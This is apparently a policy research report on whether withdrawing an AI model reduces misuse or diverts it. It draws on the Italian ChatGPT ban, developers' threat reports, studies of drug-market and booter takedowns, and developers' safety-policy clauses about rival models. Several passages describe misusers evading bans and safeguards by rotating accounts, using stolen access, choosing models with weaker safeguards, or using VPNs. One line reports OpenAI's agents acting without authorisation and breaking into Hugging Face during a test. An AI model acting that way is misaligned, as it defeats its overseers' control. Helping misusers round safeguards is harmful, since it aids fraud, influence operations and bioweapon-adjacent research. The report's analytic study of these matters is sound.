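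Users may also prepare for the next withdrawal. *Quantitative Analysis* argues that companies now need to keep several developers' models ready in case one disappears. If many do, they will switch faster next time and a withdrawal will disrupt legitimate work less, but misusers can prepare in the same way.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. Unlike Fable 5, ChatGPT kept running in other countries, so Italians could try to keep using it instead of looking for another model. One way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

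Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for signs that Italians got around their country's ban on ChatGPT. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. An index of Google searches about VPNs was 52.2 points above that estimate on the first working day of the ban, and averaged 20.6 points above it over the whole week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. About 9% more Italians than expected reached it that week through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

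These figures show that some people looked for ways around the ban, but not how many succeeded. The extra searches faded within a few days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this is consistent with people having found a way around the ban, but it could also mean that people gave up. They had no daily data on VPN use, and people use Tor for many other purposes.

Anthropic had turned Fable 5 off everywhere, so nobody could have reached it through a VPN. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, as the US order literally required, a VPN might have helped users abroad pass as Americans, because the model would still have been available to Americans.

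Researchers disagree about how much the ban affected programmers' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early draft, reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. This figure was based only on how often programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile released a finished version of their software. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper that replaced the draft does not repeat the claim. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period.

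| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and after the ban began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Output of less experienced programmers | Up | Down 15.2% |

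The two studies contradict each other on less experienced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, so they did better without it for a few days. Bonabi and colleagues think that beginners had come to depend on it. They attribute the disagreement partly to the short period the other study covered, but this cannot fully explain it, because they found that output fell by about 8% in the first week alone.

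The studies also defined beginners differently and measured different things. Bonabi and colleagues defined beginners as the quarter of programmers with the newest accounts, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky used roughly the newer half. Bonabi and colleagues counted programmers' changes, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer produced anything on a given day, so someone who made five changes instead of ten still counted as active. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they used counts, so the conflict remains unresolved.

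Whether Italians had anything to switch to matters more for a study of withdrawals, and the accounts conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Europe yet, and their account is more convincing because they give specific launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. Both teams agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that at the time mainly completed code as they typed.

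Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had moved to Copilot. Copilot fully supported only some programming languages, so if many programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in projects that used those languages. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and 8.5% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so they concluded that there was no evidence of substantial switching. However, switching would produce a difference in this direction, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount of switching.

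The researchers also tried to rule out an effect from VPNs by looking at the first week alone, assuming that few people would have set one up so soon. That assumption is doubtful, because search interest in VPNs was highest on the first working day. If many programmers did get back to ChatGPT, a complete loss of access would have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

The two bans fit the idea that losing a model affects users less when they have substitutes. Italians' output fell by about 6% when they lost ChatGPT and had few alternatives, if Bonabi and colleagues are right. Hua detected no fall among programmers who lost Fable 5 but still had Opus 4.8. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures and programmers had three more years of experience with AI by 2026.

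### What lawful users can tell us about misusers

These studies identified no misusers, and their data could not have revealed any. If one in a thousand programmers had harmful plans, Hua's group of 297 would probably have contained none. On OpenRouter, a thousand misusers who each sent ten million tokens a week would account for 0.03% of traffic. They could all switch to another model or give up without changing any developer's share in the table.

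Lawful users still provide evidence of how hard it is to switch. Hua's programmers stopped crediting Fable 5 within a day, and most of those who kept crediting Claude could carry on with the same tool and account. A misuser can change the model in a menu just as easily. Misusers might switch even faster if the new model will do what they ask, since they want something badly enough to break the rules for it. But anyone who had relied on a jailbreak for Fable 5 would first need to find out whether the next model required a different one.

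Where people go is harder to infer. An ordinary programmer has good reasons to stay with the same developer, such as a prepaid subscription and a familiar tool. A misuser has a reason to leave, because Anthropic can monitor requests and ban accounts on Opus 4.8 too. Anyone who could run GLM-5.2 on their own hardware could avoid both. Its popularity on OpenRouter shows that many customers found it useful, but not how many chose it to avoid being monitored.

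Even when the same share of misuse attempts moves to another model, the result can depend heavily on which model that is. Suppose again that people would have made 1,000 misuse attempts on a withdrawn model and 4% would have succeeded, causing 40 harms. An analyst borrows Hua's figure and assumes that 75% of attempts move to the developer's older model, where safeguards hold the success rate to 1%, and that people abandon the rest. The withdrawal then seems to prevent 32.5 harms. If the same 75% move instead to an open-weight model with a success rate of 2.5%, it prevents only about 21.

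The Italian case also suggests that people may go to some trouble to recover the model they had. Misusers may be more willing than office workers to use tools such as VPNs, which Kreitmeir and Raschky note many employers forbid on company devices. Such workarounds matter for bans that apply to one country or one group of customers, but much less when a developer turns a closed model off completely.

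The behavior of lawful users is better evidence of the benefits lost in a withdrawal than of any reduction in risk. For everyday programming, the loss appears to have been small in June 2026 because a slightly weaker model remained available. A government could therefore reasonably worry less about inconveniencing the public during a short suspension. But it should not assume that security researchers lost equally little, since neither Hua's data nor OpenRouter's separates their work from other users'.

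Developers hold records that could show directly where misusers went. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could have checked whether accounts that tried to get round the safeguards before 12 June kept trying with Opus 4.8 afterwards, and whether they tried as often. If an account became inactive, its owner might have given up or moved to a competitor. To tell which, developers would have to compare their records of suspicious accounts with one another.

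## What misusers do when an outlet closes

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report on misusers whose accounts they have closed, some of whom later reappeared on the same model or another company's. Criminologists have measured what happens to crime when police shut down illegal websites. Both are indirect evidence about the effects of withdrawing a model. A banned misuser can return to the same model under another name, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn it. But bans and withdrawals both leave the misuser to decide whether to look for an alternative.

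### Misusers who came back or changed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an online service that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service, but its operator was back within days and then sent biology questions to other, more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines.

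The operator kept using Claude to write software and needed another model only for questions Claude would refuse. So a misuser may move only some tasks to another model, which is another reason to calculate diversion shares from attempts instead of people.

According to Anthropic, safeguards also influenced which models staff at Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, used. They wanted to collect leading US models' answers to cybersecurity problems before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. They first tried Fable, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. This is only Anthropic's account, and Zhipu is a competitor. If it is accurate, these users chose a less capable Claude model because the more capable one often would not answer.

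Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes no other misuse of Fable or Mythos models. The remaining cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This fits the earlier suggestion that Fable 5, with its safeguards working, offered most misusers little they could not get elsewhere. The evidence is weak, however, because Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of those nine months and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

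One misuser, a researcher, spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Like most of the programmers in Hua's study, the researcher stayed with the same developer. Anthropic judged that both models had given limited, mostly clerical help. Retiring Sonnet 4 apparently did not stop the work, but the researcher still could not get the same help from a stronger Claude model.

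Other misusers have used the products of both companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024 to a covert influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025. In a later case, OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Anthropic investigated and found an account using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Neither case establishes that a ban led the people involved to Claude, since they may have been using both companies' models all along.

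A refusal can have the same effect as a ban. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same person later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger programme, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the organisation ran itself, especially Chinese ones. An organisation of that size could probably have planned the campaign without any AI model. OpenAI relied largely on the person's own documents, though it found online activity that matched some of the tactics the documents described.

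People with access to a substitute do not always use it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups in China that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs. They had to disguise their location to reach ChatGPT, although they could have downloaded a capable Chinese model. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. They may have thought it wrote better English, or they may have been used to it.

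A Russian-speaking criminal group tried much harder to get a model it could not get elsewhere. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed. The group already held stolen access to several developers' existing models, so it presumably expected the new one to be worth more, either for its own attacks or for resale.

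### Bans compared with withdrawals

Misusers can recover from a ban much faster than they could replace a withdrawn model. Anthropic says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second set. In Bangladesh, one person who produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. Others avoided bans by stealing access from paying customers, and one activist hacker ran a month-long campaign this way. Withdrawing the model would have cut off all these users at once, including those with stolen access. Their quick return after a ban is therefore weak evidence of how soon they could have found another equally good model.

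Some apparent substitutes may depend on the withdrawn model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding requests from Kimi users to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. It counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period and says DeepSeek did something similar. Anthropic competes with both companies, but if its claims are true, some people who switched from Claude to Kimi's online service were still using Claude and would have noticed a change if Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anyone running a downloaded copy of Kimi would have been unaffected.

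### Several models used together

Many misusers use more than one model at a time. One Chinese company operated more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were fictional. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fictional profiles, all written by Claude, in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Other developers' models made the pictures and suggested replies for the people the company had hired to appear on video calls.

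The Russian influence operation Stop News came back after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024, and used ChatGPT to write video scripts and instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) presented this as the usual pattern, in which people planned with ChatGPT and then carried out the plan with other models. OpenAI, however, could not confirm which video generators Stop News had used. In another case, a group that wrote fraudulent emails with ChatGPT had also looked into automating the work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI did not know whether the group did so.

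These cases support Williams and colleagues' suspicion that two models together are more useful to a misuser than one. How much withdrawing one of them disrupts the misuser depends on what the misuser used it for. Many models can keep up a flirtatious conversation, so the dating company could probably have replaced Claude within days. A group that relied on one model to build difficult exploits might have had nothing to replace it with.

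### People who disappear from the records

The case reports cannot be used to estimate how many misusers move to another model, because each developer sees only its own platform. Misusers who give up leave no trace there, and neither do those who move to a model on their own computer. The reports therefore mostly cover misusers who returned to the same developer or were also caught by another.

Suppose a developer bans 100 misusers. Sixty give up, 30 switch to a downloaded model, and ten open new accounts with the same developer. The developer can still observe only those ten, all of whom have continued their misuse. Judging only by its records, it would conclude that bans never stop anyone, though these bans stopped 60 people. It would also miss 30 of the 40 who continued.

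Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical. People who return within days or build a system to get round refusals are more notable than people who try once and stop. Anthropic has also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this only partly solves the problem because the sample includes only people it caught.

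The reports show that some misusers return quickly, some choose a new model for its weaker safeguards, and well-funded groups can often continue without access to any particular developer's models. The reports don't show what share of misuse moves to other models, because calculating that requires the total number of attempts people would have made if the original model had stayed available.

### When misuse moves to a downloaded model

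When misuse moves to a downloaded model, the developer can no longer monitor it or ban accounts. Investigators also lose a way to identify the people responsible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists identifying them among the company's responses to misuse.

A ban achieves little once a system no longer needs the closed model. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. The finished system ran on the service's own premises with a local AI model. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from getting more design help, but the system kept working, as it would have if Anthropic had withdrawn Claude altogether.

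Victims can lose a source of warning too. Anthropic linked a series of data thefts to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment. Because Anthropic could see what the thieves were doing with Claude, it could contact victims, other companies and the authorities. If the thieves had used a downloaded model, the victims might have learned of the theft only from the ransom demand. Governments would also have fewer leads. Anthropic learned of the bird flu researcher and the chikungunya project because the people involved had asked Claude for help.

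Less oversight is lost if misusers move to another closed model, because its developer can monitor them too. It helps if the companies exchange information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the Kenyan accounts. A withdrawal that sends 50 misusers to a well-monitored rival is therefore less harmful than one that sends them to downloaded models, even if the models are equally capable.

Monitoring has limits, though. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese police surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Such misuse may continue for months before anyone notices, and a ban may not end it, as the biology service's quick return shows. An analyst should count only the harm that monitoring would have prevented.

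ChatGPT also protects some potential victims directly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. The figure compares numbers of uses, and one successful scam may do more harm than several correct warnings prevent. But if OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, scammers who relied on it for translation could easily find another tool, while some people who had asked it for advice might not think to ask anywhere else.

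### Police closures of drug markets

Studies of police operations avoid part of the problem of people missing from the data, because researchers can measure total crime before and after a website closes. If some offenders give up, the total falls, even if nobody knows who they were.

In November 2014, Operation Onymous closed several hidden websites where dealers sold drugs anonymously, including Silk Road 2.0. In *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) compared activity on these markets before and after the operation and concluded that its effect was limited in time and scope. Some dealers retired soon afterwards, but drug prices did not rise, which suggests that drugs had not become much harder to buy. Two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, had stayed open, so buyers and dealers could trade there instead.

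In July 2017, US authorities shut down AlphaBay, then the largest market, after Dutch police had secretly taken control of Hansa, a competitor. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police collected information about them for several weeks before closing it too. In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) looked for the displaced sellers on Dream Market, the main surviving alternative, by tracing their user names and the encryption keys that sellers use to prove who they are.

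After AlphaBay closed, sellers moved to other markets much as they had after earlier closures. Hansa's closure was more disruptive, and its sellers more often took precautions such as changing their names and keys. A seller who does this loses the good reviews earned under the old name and has to win customers' trust again. Van Wegberg and Verburgh considered the improvement over earlier operations real but small. Their method has a limitation similar to the one in the AI reports, since a seller who changes both name and key is hard to distinguish from one who has quit.

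### Police closures of attack-for-hire sites

The most precise measurements come from studies of booters, websites that charge a small fee to knock a target offline by flooding it with internet traffic. Researchers can detect many of these attacks directly, without knowing which website launched them. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) applied a statistical model to five years of attack records to estimate how far the number of attacks departed from its expected level after each police action.

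"Booting the Booters" reports that closing a single booter, a site that sells denial-of-service attacks, reduced attacks significantly but only briefly, while broader action had longer effects. When the website HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

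*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger international operation, using attack records, discussions among booter users, and data on visits to the seized websites. The police seized sites in two waves, starting in December 2022. More than half of the sites in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day. All those in the second wave returned, typically within two days.

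| Police action against booters | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | Significant fall | 13 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | Down by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| First international wave, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| Second international wave, 2023 | Little change | – |

The sites that returned did so quickly, but they had lost 80–90% of their visitors. Total attacks fell by far less, presumably because many customers moved to booters that the police had not seized. Looking only at how quickly the sites reopened would have made the first wave seem like a failure, while looking only at the seized sites' visitors would have greatly exaggerated its success. Similarly, neither the reappearance of a banned misuser nor a drop in one AI model's traffic measures the change in total harm.

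Booter attacks stayed below their expected level for longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. If AI misusers took as long to recover as booter customers did, a short suspension could have reduced misuse for as long as it lasted. AI misusers probably recovered faster, because models that were comparable for simple tasks were already on the market and could be found without searching criminal forums.

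### Displacement across crime prevention

Criminologists worried about displacement long before these websites existed. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for instance to another place, time or type of offence. Crime had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime fell even where nobody had taken new measures, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

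The 26% figure is how often researchers observed any displacement, large or small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. In 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime prevented in the original area. When crime moved, the increase was generally smaller than the reduction.

The review is good evidence that offenders do not always carry on elsewhere. Burglars often act because an easy opportunity comes up, and when it disappears they may not look for another. But most of the measures protected physical places, and travelling to an unfamiliar neighbourhood is less convenient than opening another website. Evaluators may also have missed crime that moved to places or types of offence they were not measuring. The 26% should therefore not be used as a diversion share for AI misuse.

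### Why some closures had more effect

The studies' results suggest several causes, though the studies were not designed to compare them. The availability of a replacement seems to matter most. Onymous left two large drug markets open, and the trade recovered. A broad closure leaves users fewer alternatives, which helps explain why the FBI's 2018 operation had a longer effect than the seizure of single booters.

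The number of sites closed cannot be the whole explanation, since the second international wave also closed several booters and had little effect. By then the operators had been through one round of seizures and may have kept spare addresses and copies of their sites ready. A second withdrawal of an AI model might likewise disrupt misusers less than the first.

Closures also do more damage when they make users distrust the alternatives. After the police operation at Hansa, sellers could not be sure whether the next market was also run by police. Vu and colleagues found similar worries in discussions among booter users, and some operators left the business. These changes built up over the whole campaign, so a study of the weeks after a single seizure could miss them.

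Commitment probably explains much of the difference between offenders. A booter customer may be a teenager who wants to win an online game, and might lose interest if the usual site disappears. A drug dealer who depends on the income has much more reason to keep going. The people in the AI threat reports include both kinds. OpenAI says large scam centres very often try to resume after a ban and change their behaviour to avoid detection. The booter results are a better guide to how the opportunistic misusers in Commey's model would respond, while the evidence from drug markets is more useful for predicting the more determined ones.

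### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

After a drug market closes, its users have to settle on the same new market, because sellers need buyers and buyers need reviews they can trust. Someone who downloads an AI model needs no other users, so they can switch alone, immediately, and without losing a reputation. Displacement to open-weight models could therefore be faster and more complete than displacement between drug markets, at least among people able to run a suitable model.

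Trust matters to misusers who rely on intermediaries. According to Anthropic, one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but gave customers a different model and software that stole their passwords. A buyer cheated this way may be wary of the next seller. Closing such resellers could therefore resemble closing a booter, because customers who lack the skill to manage alone would have to find another supplier and decide whether to trust it.

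Booters are also much alike, and a dealer can list the same drugs on any market. AI models differ more, especially at building difficult exploits, so the crime studies probably overstate displacement for such tasks. The studies may understate it for scam messages, fake news and simple software flaws, because dozens of models are good enough for those.

The police operations also frightened people in a way that withdrawing a model would not. Arrests accompanied the FBI's 2018 seizures, and Hansa's users had reason to think the police knew who they were. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it threatened no misuser with prosecution, and lawful users lost the model at the same time. A misuser would have learned only that one model was unavailable, and could still have chosen Opus 4.8 from the menu.

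## What developers' policies and the law say about rivals' models

Several AI developers have published policies that let them consider rivals' models when deciding how carefully to protect their own. These policies deal mainly with release, and few specify when a company should withdraw a model already in use, so applying them to a withdrawal usually involves some inference. EU and US law give governments powers over models already on the market, and lawmakers have been more reluctant than developers to accept a rival's model as an excuse.

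### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The most explicit provision is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI classes a model as High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework classes a model as Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

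In a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another company developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It reasons that this could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

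- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. The criticism focused on OpenAI's one-sentence summary, which mentions that the company "may adjust" its requirements but leaves out the conditions.

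OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account without invoking the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to this step, so the group could in principle accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without OpenAI announcing it. The safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

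Rivals' models matter much less when OpenAI decides how dangerous a model is. For biology, the High threshold depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that crosses this threshold is therefore classified as High even if several competitors sell equally capable models. In effect, OpenAI classifies such a model against a fixed baseline but uses a changing one to decide how well to protect it.

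The framework's rules on safeguards set no point at which OpenAI must withdraw a deployed model. OpenAI promises to check any evidence that safeguards are failing and to review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The clause on rivals could still affect whether OpenAI withdraws a model. If someone found a jailbreak for a deployed High model and a competitor offered the same capability with weaker protection, OpenAI could lower its safeguard requirement and keep the model online, provided that it met the three conditions.

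### OpenAI's later rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It contains no clause on lowering safeguards because of a rival. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model until the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Competitors' models can still affect the risk assessment, since OpenAI lists market analyses among its sources of information. The framework has no explicit rule on withdrawing a model, but it commits OpenAI to investigate and contain safety incidents, and containment could include taking a model offline.

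OpenAI uses both documents, but it chose the newer one as the safety framework that California law requires. The clause on rivals and its three conditions are in the older one, so they are probably voluntary. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under that clause, it would still be bound by the newer document's limit on risk.

In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as a rewrite. The announcement covers stronger isolation of test systems, closer monitoring and more evidence that models behave as intended, but it does not mention the clause on rivals.

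OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to that version and classed the new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework, so the 2025 clause seems to remain in place.

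### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a stronger commitment in its first safety policy, published in 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

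Version 2.2 also had an explicit rule for withdrawing deployed models. If a model needed stronger safeguards and Anthropic could not provide even adequate temporary ones, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the original met the standard. The rule rested on the assumption that an adequate substitute might come from the same developer.

In a footnote to the commitment, however, Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception predated OpenAI's similar clause of April 2025.

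Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), citing a "collective action problem". It argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

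The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its model will not make attacks with these weapons significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. For more dangerous capabilities, its recommendations for the industry go well beyond its own plans.

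Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles Parfit's conditional agreement, but the promises in Parfit's version take effect together. Anthropic instead waits for evidence of what others are doing, and if every company did that, none would start following the recommendations.

Anthropic no longer has a fixed rule that would trigger a pause. Instead, every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying them. Writing the report at least makes Anthropic reconsider models already on sale, and could lead it to withdraw one. However, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits in each report, so outsiders cannot tell in advance what result would require it to withdraw a model.

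Its reasons for dropping the pledge apply only partly to withdrawal. A company that stops developing new models may fall behind and lose influence over the industry, but one that takes a single model offline for a few weeks can keep training that model's successor and selling its other models. It loses revenue and perhaps customers, but much less of its ability to do research than it would in a development pause. The collective action argument is therefore weaker for a short withdrawal than for a long pause.

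Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. It repeats the collective action argument and the statement that the feared situation has not arisen. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is more precise, and depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote suggests judging this against a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023. At least for this threshold, Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore does not treat its own models as less dangerous because of its rivals' latest models.

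### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that safeguards are worth much less if only some developers use them, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's clause and has no comparable list of conditions.

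In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If existing tools, which might include a rival's model, already made the attack possible, Meta could conclude that its own model had not reached the most serious threshold. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's but excluded advanced AI from the comparison.

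xAI dealt more directly with withdrawal. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it wrote that it might shut a system down completely for a time if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. The shutdown would last until xAI had developed a more targeted response. The word "unjustifiably" leaves room for xAI to argue that a shutdown would achieve nothing because users could turn to a competitor. But "may" also leaves the decision to xAI even when the condition is met.

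### Arguments for and against the clauses

The argument for a clause like OpenAI's is that a company should not burden its users for no benefit. Strict safeguards block some legitimate work, as Fable 5's customers found when the model returned with a new filter. If everyone who would misuse the model can get the same help from a less protected rival, the safeguards prevent no harm. The company may also lose customers to that rival, so that more people use the less careful company's model. A clause with published conditions is at least more transparent than lowering safeguards without explanation.

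An invented example shows how much depends on which developer's model misusers choose. Five developers each face 1,000 misuse attempts. Four block 99% of them and the fifth blocks 90%, so 140 attempts succeed. The four stricter developers then cite the fifth to justify lowering their block rate to 91%, which is still higher than the fifth's.

If misusers stay with the models they were already using, relaxing the safeguards on the other four models raises successful attempts from 140 to 460. But if all misusers know about the fifth model and can use it, they will already have moved there, and 500 attempts succeed with or without the change. OpenAI's first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would forbid the change in the first case and allow it in the second. To apply the condition, OpenAI would need to know the diversion share for misusers, which nobody has measured.

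The first case also shows how developers can cite one another as they lower their safeguards. Each reduction adds 80 successful attempts, but it looks smaller than the last because the total keeps growing. The increase is 57% for the first developer (from 140 to 220) and 21% for the fourth (from 380 to 460). OpenAI's third condition does not prevent this, because a developer's safeguards only have to be stronger than those of the rival it cites, so all five could end up close to the weakest.

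OpenAI's requirement to confirm what the rival has done could prevent some of this. But outsiders can rarely see all of a company's safeguards, as Williams and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI wrote in November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If so, it will seldom be able to confirm rigorously that a competitor's protections are weaker, and the clause will rarely apply unless OpenAI becomes less strict about what counts as confirmation. OpenAI would also be judging a question in which it has a commercial interest.

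The clause also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker without requiring it to raise them when a rival's are stronger. The 2025 exception in Anthropic's old policy had the same weakness. Anthropic's newer policy is better in this respect because its promise depends on others meeting a high standard.

The argument for these clauses also applies only to deliberate misuse. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, partly because its agents had acted without authorisation, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A competitor's equally capable model would not have made OpenAI's agents safer. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between misuse and risks from the model's own actions, although its condition on overall risk should prevent the company from using a rival as an excuse when its own model is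 the danger.

Both companies want common rules, which would make such clauses less necessary because a developer would have less reason to lower its standards in response to a competitor. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass agreed capability thresholds, so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Common rules would still need to address models already on sale, and neither proposal covers them in detail.

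### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models, offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

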